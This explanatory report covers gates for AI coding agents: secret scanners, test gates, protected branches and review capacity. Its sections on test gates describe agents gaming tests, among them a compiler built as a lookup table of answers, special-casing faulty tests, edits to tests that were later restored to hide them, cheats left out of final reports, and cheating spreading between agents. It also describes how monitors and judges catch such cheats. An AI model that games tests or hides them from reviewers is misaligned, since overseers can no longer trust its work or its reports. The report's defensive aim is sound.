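Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public repositories containing 15,084 genuine secrets, counting repeated copies. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%. The paper's text puts its recall at 6%, but in the detailed results it was 3% if the scanner had to report each copy in the right commit, file and line, and 36% if it only had to find each secret somewhere in the repository.

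By the looser measure, the open-source scanner Gitleaks found 88% of the secrets, with a precision of 46%. The comparison somewhat favoured Gitleaks, because the benchmark's secrets were collected with Gitleaks and TruffleHog. A third scanner, SpectralOps, found 67% but raised more than 1.5 million alerts, of which only 4,777 were correct.

Those results are out of date, since the scanners have changed a good deal since 2023, but the trade-off between precision and recall remains. A gate that blocks work needs high precision, or developers will get used to overriding it. A scanner that only compiles a list for later review can accept more false alarms in exchange for higher recall.

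*Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) examines how the characters around a key affect whether scanners detect it. Mishra tested Gitleaks, TruffleHog and GitHub Autopilot, an open-source project that Mishra wrote. Developers usually test a rule on a few sample keys in quotation marks. Mishra instead generated large numbers of fake keys from the scanners' own patterns and placed them in 12 settings, such as a web address, a list or the input to a function.

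In ten of the settings, Autopilot's rules caught at least 99.8% of the keys. They caught only 52% of the keys that ended in a hyphen. An entropy check caught another 23% but ranked them as less serious, and the remaining 25% went unreported.

Five rules were responsible because each required a "word boundary" after the key, which is a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets any other character. A hyphen followed by a quotation mark doesn't form such a boundary, so the rules rejected the whole key or matched only part of it.

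For the email service SendGrid, the fault affects one key in 64, assuming that each of the 64 permitted characters is equally likely to come last. A company with 50 SendGrid keys would then have a better than even chance of owning at least one that the scanner cannot detect:

1 − (63/64)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.54

Mishra's first repair let the rules accept a final hyphen but also prohibited a hyphen immediately after the key. All five rules then caught the keys they had missed, but a further test revealed that two of them no longer caught keys that ended in a letter or digit and were followed by a hyphen in the surrounding text. Those two rules had caught such keys before the repair. A second version, which prohibited only a letter, digit or underscore after the key, worked in both cases. Anyone who changes a gate's rules should test the cases that used to work as well as the one that failed.

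Gitleaks had a different fault. For six of the nine key types it covered in this test, the rule accepted only certain characters after the key, such as a quotation mark or a space, so it missed keys followed by a comma or a closing bracket, both common in code. The fix is to accept more characters and repeat the tests.

Surrounding characters did not stop TruffleHog from detecting keys, but it recognized only six of the ten key types in the comparison when each key was alone in a file. It did better when related keys appeared together, as they often do in real settings files.

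Mishra found no significant difference in recall between the three scanners. The raw figures seem to contradict this, since Autopilot found all ten key types, Gitleaks eight or nine, and TruffleHog six. But each scanner caught either all 40 samples of a type or none of them, so the 400 samples amount to only ten independent observations. The largest gap was between Autopilot and TruffleHog, which differed on four types, all in Autopilot's favour. If the two were equally good, a split that one-sided would still occur by chance one time in eight:

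2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

The scanners also searched 292,527 lines of real code from four open-source projects. Autopilot raised 0.034 false alarms per 1,000 lines, Gitleaks 0.208 and TruffleHog 0.233. Most of the gap came from one project, Autopilot itself, whose test files contain many fake keys that the Autopilot scanner ignores. In the other three projects combined, Autopilot raised 10 false alarms, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27. TruffleHog might have raised fewer with its live check, which was off during the test.

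Autopilot had come last on an artificial set of harmless strings, raising 17 false alarms while the other scanners raised none. The ranking therefore depended on the test material, and a company would learn more by running the scanners on its own code.

### Whether agents leak more secrets

GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. It reports a leak rate of 3.2% for commits that Claude Code co-authored, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

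The 1.5% rate seems to count secrets per 100 commits, because it matches GitGuardian's total number of secrets divided by its 1.94 billion commits. If so, a commit with ten keys would count ten times.

The difference between the two rates is a correlation, and other causes could explain some or all of it. Claude Code's commits may be larger. If they contained just over twice as much code as the average commit, the same leak rate per line would produce this gap. People may also use coding agents more often for projects that connect to many outside services and so need more keys. Inexperience could matter too, since 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year.

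GitGuardian cautions against blaming the gap on the tool alone, because developers decide what to accept and push. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its figures depend on its own scanner's accuracy. By GitGuardian's count, secrets rose by 34% in 2025 and commits by 43%, so the overall number of secrets per commit fell by about 6% as agents spread.

A better study would give similar tasks to the same developers with and without an agent, and count leaks per line of code. Still, the volume of an agent's work alone justifies using a scanner. At GitGuardian's rate, agents that made 100 commits a day would leak about three secrets a day.

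The evidence is clearer for one way agents leak secrets. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company Apiiro into Claude Code's "don't ask again" approvals. Claude Code saves an approved command as a permission rule. If the command contains a password, the saved rule can contain it too, and the developer may publish the rules file with the rest of the project. Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets, including database passwords, in 1,994 repositories. To avoid this, developers can keep passwords out of commands and exclude the file of personal permission rules from commits.

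Secrets also leak through the files that connect agents to tools through MCP. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and confirmed that 2,117 of them still worked. It partly blames setup guides that tell users to write keys directly into the file.

### Keys outside the scan

A scanner checks only the text it receives. According to GitGuardian, about 28% of incidents start entirely outside code repositories, in workplace tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste passwords while trying to fix urgent problems.

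Agents create more places for a key to end up. If a coding agent opens a settings file, any key in it enters the prompt and may appear in a saved transcript. A failing test can print a key into a log. A scan of the next push would miss these keys because they were never committed.

The best remedy is still to block the agent's access to the folders that hold keys. A company can also scan tool results and remove any keys before the harness passes them to the model. That filter would have the same blind spots as any other scanner. (The section on merge and deployment rules covers what can happen when an agent uses a key it has found.)

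Keys can also enter an application after the code has passed every scan. Some build systems insert them while turning source code into the finished program, so the repository never contains them. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) examined about 2,000 web applications and related assets at one organization and found that 113 of them sent working keys to visitors' browsers.

Gorijala then tested nine scanners on 194 secrets from those applications. The best scanner that only read the files found 36.6% of them. The best one designed for running applications found 77.8%, partly because it could detect keys that the application decrypts only when it runs. Twenty-seven of the secrets (13.9%) were missed by all nine scanners. These figures come from one organization that relies heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so rates elsewhere could be quite different.

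Better scanning would catch more of these keys, but it isn't needed if the company keeps the key on its own server and has the browser send requests there. The server adds the key to each request before forwarding it, so visitors never receive the key.

### Why deletion is not enough

Suppose the shop's payment key has reached a public repository. Deleting it from the test file changes only the latest version, because Git keeps the earlier ones. An engineer can rewrite the project's history to remove the key from those versions too, but that doesn't affect copies other people have already downloaded.

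The shop therefore has to revoke the key, which means telling the payment company to stop accepting it. Every copy then becomes useless, including those the shop doesn't know about. The shop also needs to give its payment service a new key and check the payment company's logs to see whether anyone else used the old one.

If the shop revokes the old key before installing the new one, customers can't pay until the new key is in place, but installing the new key first gives a thief more time to use the old one. With a public leak, a short interruption is usually the smaller risk. The shop can shorten the interruption by practising or automating the switch.

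Many companies leave exposed keys in use. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The company suggests that teams hesitate to replace keys because they fear outages. The work can also be slow; GitHub needed nine months to clear more than 20,000 secret alerts across 15,000 of its own repositories.

A key's issuer can sometimes act faster than its owner. GitHub runs a programme that notifies participating companies when it finds one of their keys. When Basak and colleagues checked in 2023, 66 companies had joined.

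Least privilege limits the damage here too. The shop's coding agent needs only a short-lived test key for its work on duplicate charges. A test key can't charge a real card, so a leak the scanner missed would do little harm.

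## Test gates

A test gate relies on automated tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These tests can catch a fault that charges customers twice. A secret scanner can find a leaked key but would miss that fault, because it reads a change without running it.

### How a required check works

When the coding agent opens its pull request, the company's CI system copies the code onto a clean machine, runs the tests and sends the result to the server that hosts the code. An administrator has marked this check as required, so for a commit c the server applies a simple rule:

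allow(merge of c) ⇔ every required check has a recorded pass for c

The rule is deterministic because it uses only recorded results, but the tests may not be, since a program can behave differently between runs.

Each test result applies to one commit, and the tests must be run again after any new edit. Otherwise the agent could pass the tests with one version and merge another.

CI also has to test the agent's change together with other recent changes. Suppose the agent's fix calls the function `charge`, and a colleague meanwhile renames that function. Each change passes the tests by itself, but the combined code breaks. CI can catch this by testing a trial merge with the latest version of the main branch. Busy projects often use a merge queue, which tests each change together with those ahead of it.

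The tests are usually in the same repository as the code, and the file that defines which tests CI runs is often there too, so a pull request can change all of them. Without further protection, an agent that deletes a failing test gets the same passing result as one that fixes the fault.

The company's CI system sends the result to the server in a short message with the commit, the check's name and the outcome. The server should accept this message only from that CI system, a restriction GitHub supports, and the agent's account should have no permission to post results.

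If CI crashes and never reports, the merge stays blocked, so the gate fails closed. But GitHub counts a skipped check as passing. If the payment tests run only when someone edits the payment folder, a harmful change to shared code that the payment service uses could be merged untested.

A pass permits the merge as far as this gate is concerned. Other rules may still require a person's approval or delay the release.

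### What a pass establishes

The shop's test sends one $40 purchase twice and checks that the customer pays once. A pass shows that the code charged the customer once for that purchase, on that machine, during that run. The test doesn't cover two retries that arrive at the same instant, or two customers whose purchases share a label.

Engineers rely on tests because a programmer who makes the tested cases work without special-casing them usually makes similar cases work too. This inference is weaker if an agent can see the tests and aims to pass them. For example, if a test checks that an order isn't charged twice, the agent could write code that blocks the second charge only for the order number in the test. That code would pass the test but still charge real customers twice.

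A large test suite can also leave out a whole kind of input. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but only 83.3% of 299 tests that the researchers chose. The standard suite checked only that valid programs ran correctly. Nearly all the failures in the researchers' tests involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two.

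### The gap between visible and held-out tests

The main part of SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests, which it can run any number of times. The researchers score the result on held-out tests that the agent never sees.

The visible tests check single features, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group the rows of one table. A held-out test would do both in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a program that fully meets it should pass both sets of tests.

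The gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate:

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

The experiments used Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, with several models. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests with every model, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely and were generally lower for weaker models.

The gap also grew with program size, which Zhao and colleagues measured by the number of lines in their reference solution. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size is only a rough guide, though, because the trend explains about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

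### Gaming or unfinished work

Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent has gamed the tests. Their own examples suggest that this is not always the case.

In one clear case of gaming, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked them up. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

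A database from another run passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Joining and grouping each worked separately, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. The researchers acknowledge that this wasn't deliberate. They found that such failures were common and that deliberate exploits were rare.

Honest work can produce a gap because combinations of features are harder than single features. Before Codex built the lookup table, the same run produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, a gap of 10 points. A program that does nothing would have no gap because it would fail both sets. The gap is therefore a poor measure of an agent's honesty. The held-out score is more useful for a merge decision because it bears directly on whether the program works.

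The researchers also tried adding combination tests to the visible set. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could apparently do the work but hadn't done it without a visible test. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. More visible tests help if the agent has overlooked something it can do, but they may not help if the work is too hard for it.

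The lookup table also shows the danger of choosing between attempts by their test scores. The search software around Codex picked the table over the genuine compiler because the table passed more visible tests. A company that runs five agents on one bug and keeps the version that passes the most tests could make the same mistake.

More attempts may increase this risk. In an earlier study, included in the SpecBench paper's appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The agents could measure the speed of each program by itself, while the researchers measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. The success rate was 26.4 percentage points higher on the agents' measure than on the researchers' after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100.

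### Tests that no honest solution can pass

ImpossibleBench makes cheating easier to identify by making honest success impossible. It changes the tests of ordinary programming tasks so that a program can pass only by violating the instructions. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, and in the other, two tests contradict each other.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave these tasks to three Claude models. The agents could read the tests, run them and submit up to three times.

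| Model | Passed with one wrong test | Passed with contradictory tests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

The models always cheated by changing the code to pass the incorrect test, for example by adding a branch for that one input. This method can't satisfy two contradictory tests, which explains the column of zeros. Sonnet's overall cheating rate of 21.7% therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and it cheated on 43% of the tasks where the method could work. Haiku is the smallest of the three models and cheated least, so a stronger model doesn't necessarily cheat less.

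Limiting the number of failed attempts would not have prevented 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh studied, because the agent wrote them in its first version of the code, before it had run any test. Some of the 55 came from runs with a warning in the prompt.

Some test suites contain wrong tests. For example, someone may type an expected total of $10.50 where the right answer is $10.05. A good engineer would leave the test failing and report the mistake, but a gate that accepts only a pass blocks an agent that does the same. A company can add a third outcome, in which the agent disputes a test and a person decides.

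A small pilot suggests that inviting such reports helps. Ghosh gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, impossible tasks and told it not to edit the tests. When also asked to say if the tests could not all pass, the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that request, it declared the job done in 4 of 12 runs, although it disclosed the problem in its report each time.

### The effect of one sentence

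Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's prompt and repeated 60 of the tasks that had one wrong test.

| Added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The sentences had no measurable effect on honest work. Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks with each sentence and 29 without, although a modest loss could go undetected in a sample that small. When Ghosh repeated the comparison for the recording notice, the number of cheats fell from 24 to 6.

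The instruction not to special-case tests had the largest effect, even though it doesn't mention an observer. Ghosh takes this as evidence that a simple fear of getting caught doesn't explain the results. In a further experiment, the agent had a second shell that the prompt falsely described as unrecorded. The agent cheated on 4 of 60 tasks but never used that shell to write a cheat.

A sentence like this takes almost no effort to add, so a company has little reason to leave it out. But the results cover only one model and one wording of each sentence, and another model might not follow it.

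### Fixed rules against a model-based judge

Ghosh compared two ways of finding the 55 cheats after the fact. One was a set of fixed rules that looked for signs such as edited tests, network attempts and values copied from the tests into the code. The other was a model-based judge, a second language model that read the record of the run.

The rules caught 27 of the 55 cheats and the judge caught all 55. Each also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. The rules' five flags were for real network attempts, and the judge's were also for real behaviour, such as changing the code to fit a faulty test in an ordinary task.

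The most useful rule searched the code for values copied from the tests. It caught 20 of the 44 cheats that Ghosh had set aside to evaluate it, and flagged none of the honest runs. It missed cheats that contained no distinctive value, such as code that returned zero whenever an input was zero. The same code may be correct in another program, so detecting these cheats requires information about the program's purpose.

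The judge's perfect score needs some caution. If it missed 5% of such cheats in general, it would still catch 55 in a row about 6% of the time:

0.95⁵⁵ ≈ 0.06

These cheats were also easy to recognize. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agent disclosed the special case in all 55 runs, and a judge that read only the report caught every cheat. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. The judge also caught all 140 cheats in a set of scripted runs, many of which disguised the change. However, the judge came from the same model family as the agents, and an agent trained to get past such a judge might be harder to catch.

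A company could let the rule about copied values block a merge, since it raised no false alarms in this test, and send the judge's suspicions to a person. (A later section weighs model-based judges more generally.)

### How much models differ

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, lists cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker's front page with four from *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch by 东方财富网.

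| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. For example, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. But the differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, so switching models could change how much a company can trust a passing test.

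The rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat on a company's own tests, because Gray Swan's scenarios cover more than programming. In one that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a file another team was still using.

Whether an agent cheats on tests can also depend on what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. The agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a cheating teammate's accepted work, 94% cheated.

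Rejecting a teammate's cheat gave only partial protection, as 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. A company whose agents share a repository should therefore block the merge and also remove cheats from places where other agents will read them, including closed pull requests and shared notes.

### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. It may depend on the order in which two programs finish, on the clock or on a slow network. If each of 200 tests fails wrongly 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one false failure is:

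1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

The gate would block about 18% of good changes on the first run. Developers and agents soon learn that a failure may not mean the change is bad, and many teams set CI to rerun failed tests automatically.

With up to three tries per test, these false blocks almost disappear, because a good change would have to fail the same test three times in a row. But retries also help bad changes. Suppose the agent's fix for the duplicate charges fails only when two requests overlap, and this happens in 70% of test runs. The chance that the faulty code passes at least once in three tries is:

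1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

Without retries, a change with this fault would pass the check 30% of the time. The retries more than double the chance that the fault reaches the main version. If an agent can restart the check whenever it fails, that chance rises to about 97% after ten tries.

The opposite policy is to require three passes in a row. The faulty fix would then get through only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but applying the rule to all 200 tests would block about 45% of good changes. A compromise is to require three passes only from tests directly relevant to the change. With ten such tests, this would block about 3% of good changes, and the other 190 tests could still be retried after a failure.

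A team can also run a failed test several times on the unchanged main version. If it sometimes fails there too, the new code is probably not the cause. The team should record every attempt, including those before the final pass, and limit how often an agent can restart a check. Many teams move flaky tests to a separate list so that they no longer block merges. But a flaky test may be the only one that catches a timing fault, so someone needs to repair the test promptly.

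### Tests that are too strict

Even a reliable test can block good work if it checks the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change. Such a test may require an error message or function name that isn't in the task description, and so reject a different solution that works equally well.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of how to train coding agents, describes worse mismatches in tasks drawn from public projects. Some tests checked a feature unrelated to the written task, and others required the output to contain the original programmer's typos. Many more of these bad tasks were among those the model never solved than among those it solved often. When agents repeatedly fail the same test, a person should check the test as well as the agents' work.

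### Tests the agent cannot edit

The simplest protection against edited tests is to have CI replace the pull request's test folder and settings with a copy the agent can't change before running the tests. The agent can still add its own tests, which CI also runs.

Agents interfere with tests often enough to justify running the gate on a fresh copy of them. In an automated review of an internal Qwen model's runs, the Qwen Team found tampering with the tests in 3.7% of runs and with the surrounding test software in 8.3%. Ghosh also found three runs in which Sonnet changed the impossible test, ran it and then restored the original, so the final files showed no sign of the edit. A fresh copy would have kept such edits from affecting the gate's result.

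Protected tests slow work down when a change is meant to alter the program's behaviour. For example, if a shop decides to refund delivery fees, correct code will fail the old tests for refund amounts, and someone other than the agent will have to update them.

The code under test usually runs on the same machine as the tests, so it could interfere with them. CI can keep the expected answers and the final comparison in a separate environment that the code can't reach.

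None of this prevents special-casing. All 55 cheats in Ghosh's study left the tests unchanged in the final files, so locking the tests would not have stopped them.

### Held-out tests

An agent can't write a special case for an input it has never seen. The lookup-table compiler passed none of SpecBench's held-out tests. Ghosh's cheats would all have failed the original, correct versions of the tests that ImpossibleBench altered.

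For the duplicate-charge fix, a company might let the agent see the test with one repeated purchase. It could hide tests in which two retries overlap, a customer buys the same item twice on purpose, or a refund arrives between the charge and the retry. The agent's instructions have to cover the hidden cases too, or the gate would block it for breaking a rule nobody gave it.

Held-out tests become less useful as information about them leaks. An agent may find the tests in another folder, an old log or the project's history. NIST, the US standards agency, calls a related problem in evaluations "solution contamination", where an agent solves a task using information it shouldn't have had. The remedy is to store the tests and their logs where the agent can't access them and run the tests only on the company's server.

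The gate's messages can leak information too. If a refusal shows the input and the expected answer, the agent can write a special case for it on the next attempt. But an agent that learns only that "a hidden test failed" may not know what to fix. In the ActPlane experiments, agents complied far more often when a refusal explained the problem. A reasonable compromise is to name the requirement, such as "overlapping retries must produce one charge", and keep the exact inputs hidden. The company can also limit attempts and replace tests whose details have leaked.

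A held-out suite is still a finite set of cases. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap shows only that a program handles the combinations they tested, not that it is correct.

### Checking the tests themselves

Agents often write tests along with their code, and a test that can't fail gives no protection. One simple check is to run each new test for a bug fix on both versions of the code, where it should fail on the old one and pass on the new one. The Qwen Team used this check when building training tasks, and CI could enforce it as a fixed rule. The team notes that the check doesn't establish whether the test matches what the task asked for.

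Mutation testing goes further by planting many small faults in the code. A program might delete a line, replace "greater than" with "less than" or remove a condition, and then run the tests against each altered version. If a test fails, the suite has detected the fault. The score is:

score = faults detected ÷ (faults planted − harmless changes)

Harmless changes leave the program's behaviour the same, so no test could detect them. If a tool plants 50 faults, 5 of them are harmless and the tests detect 36 of the remaining 45, the score is 36 ÷ 45, or 80%.

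The undetected faults are often more useful than the score. Suppose the payment service recognizes a repeated purchase by its customer and label, and a planted fault makes it compare only the label. If every test uses the same customer, all the tests still pass, and the engineer learns that none of them covers two customers whose purchases share a label. In that case, the fault would give the second customer the goods for free.

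Planting 500 faults and running a two-minute suite on each takes nearly 17 hours of machine time, so a company may have to test only the lines that changed. Someone also has to judge which undetected faults are harmless.

Mutation testing measures how sensitive the tests are to changes in existing code, so it can't plant a fault in a feature that nobody wrote. A bad test can also score well. For example, a test that wrongly expects the customer to be charged twice will detect many changes to the faulty code. If the agent has special-cased a visible test, removing that special case makes the test fail, so the tool counts the planted fault as detected and doesn't flag the special case.

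### Separate test authors

If the same agent writes the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. An agent that misreads the shop's rule as blocking all repeat purchases within an hour will write code that does so and a test that confirms it. The test will pass even though the code stops customers from buying a second coffee within the hour.

An engineer or a second agent can write the tests from the specification without seeing the code. A second agent is cheaper than an engineer, but if it runs on the same model as the first, it may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. A different model reduces this risk, and a person who knows the business can settle the ambiguity before either agent starts. For the shop, that person might only need to write ten example purchases with the correct charge for each.

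Independence doesn't guarantee complete coverage. Nobody wrote the C compiler's standard suite for Claude, and it still left out invalid programs.

### Patches that pass but maintainers would reject

Good code must also meet requirements that tests rarely cover. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compares test results with the decisions of people who maintain real projects. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

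Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' approval rates by this baseline, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%.

After this adjustment, the agents' approval rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test score. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the original problem.

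METR used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't interpret the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do.

The tests wrongly rejected patches less often than they wrongly accepted them. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. In these projects, failing the tests was much stronger evidence against a patch than passing was in its favour.

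A company can turn some of the maintainers' objections into more required checks. Software can check formatting and naming rules, and a larger test suite can catch more patches that break other code. It is harder to write a fixed rule for whether a patch is needlessly long or will be difficult to maintain, so the person who approves the merge usually judges that.

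## Merge and deployment rules

Whoever approves a merge judges the things that tests can't, such as whether the code will be hard to maintain. A protected branch makes that approval compulsory. A branch is one line of versions of the same code, and the main branch usually holds the version that the company releases. If main is protected, the server accepts changes only through pull requests that meet certain conditions. For a pull request whose latest commit is c, a typical rule adds an approval to the required checks:

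allow(merge) ⇔ (every required check has passed on c) and (an account other than the author's has approved c)

Accountants use the same separation of author and approver when one employee prepares a payment and another signs it.

Like a test result, an approval applies to one commit, and the server can dismiss it if the author adds another. Manji (2026, *Who Approved This?*) studied the records of Bashi AI, a London start-up where agents contributed to about 84% of merged pull requests. In under three weeks, GitHub dismissed 106 of the company's approvals. In 29 cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer described re-approving an unchanged edit as "close to zero effort". A merge queue avoids some of these repeat approvals because it doesn't add a commit to the pull request.

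The server checks an approval's status and ignores the comment attached to it. One engineer approved two pull requests "with one precondition", and both were merged without the precondition being met. A reviewer with a condition should formally request changes instead, which blocks the merge.

Most agent pull requests stop at the approval step. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Of those approved, 95% of the agent pull requests and 96% of the human ones were merged. Without such an approval, 12% of the agent pull requests and 61% of the human ones were still merged, which is about 8% of all agent pull requests and 29% of all human ones. The human authors usually merged these themselves. An agent working through an account that can merge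 without approval can do the same.

### GitHub's Copilot cloud agent

Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's own coding agent. A developer gives it a task, and it proposes a change as a draft pull request. Because it has its own identity, GitHub can apply rules to the agent that don't apply to the developer. The main restrictions in GitHub's documentation each address a particular risk:

| Restriction | What could happen without it |
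|---|---|
| The agent can push to only one branch | It could change the main version or work on other branches |
| It can't run Git commands directly, only make simple pushes | It could rewrite the project's history |
| It can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review | Code could reach the main version without any person's involvement |
| The person who requested the change can't approve it | One person could put a change through alone, with the agent as its nominal author |
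| Automated workflows wait for a person | The agent's code could run with the company's keys before anyone had read it |
| Only people with write access can start the agent, and it never receives other people's comments | An outsider could steer it |

The agent can normally push only to a new branch that GitHub creates for the task. If a developer mentions the agent in an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch instead. According to Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, the agent can't access any other repository.

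The ban on approval by the requester also covers scheduled work. GitHub attributes an automation's pull request to the person who created the automation, who then can't approve it. However, the ban only matters if the repository requires approvals. Otherwise, the engineer who requested a change could apparently review and merge it alone.

Workflows are automated jobs that run on GitHub's servers, and they often include the CI tests. They may have access to tokens that can change the repository or to keys for other services. Before approving a workflow run, a person should check whether the pull request changes the files that define the workflows.

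An administrator can relax several of these protections. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets workflows start without approval, because waiting for a person delays the test results. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. An administrator can reduce this risk by giving the workflows a read-only token and keeping deployment keys out of them.

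Administrators can also change or disable the firewall that limits the agent's internet access. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* describes how they can switch off individual checks on the agent's code, for example if a security scan takes too long on a large project.

Another setting, available since September 2026, lets Copilot's code reviewer, a separate product, give approvals that count toward the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that the setting is off by default and that a new commit dismisses Copilot's approval, as it would a person's. In a repository that requires one approval, turning it on lets a change satisfy the rule without any person having read it.

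### Agents that use a person's account

These restrictions work only if GitHub can distinguish the agent from a person. At Bashi AI, agents used the engineers' own accounts. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions through a single account that could open, approve and merge pull requests.

Between 3 and 16 October 2026, people and agents at the company merged 263 pull requests into main, excluding automatic dependency updates. Every one had a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's. But in 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those, there were also signs that an agent had written the change, though GitHub's records showed one person approving another's code.

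Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. Some of the 71 merges therefore did have a human decision behind them, but an auditor can't tell how many. The other 192 merges had approvals from engineers' accounts, though agents may have been involved in those too. One engineer used agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checked their findings and made the decision.

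The first remedy is to give each agent its own account. That isn't enough by itself, because on GitHub the permission to open pull requests also lets an account review them. Manji recommends a code-owners file, which names the people responsible for each part of the code, with a rule that one of them must approve. If the file lists only people, agents can still comment and submit reviews, but their approvals don't count. The agents must also have no access to those people's logins. (Manji's account could switch off the branch protection too, a problem for the next section.)

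### How much people can review

A gate has limited capacity even when a person approves the changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5, and they can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

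The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
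| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. Most reviewers probably didn't find the time to read twice as much code with the same care, though someone who approves without commenting may still have read the code carefully.

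Despite all this, the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise. That share only reflects problems that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. It leaves out faults that nobody has noticed or that a developer fixed with another edit, and it doesn't measure whether the code will be hard to maintain.

The share of changes that are reverted can also hold steady or fall while the total number of reverts grows. He and colleagues estimate that developers' use of AI by April 2026 was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the share fell. They found no clear increase in bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but they couldn't check whether the fixes involved the same files.

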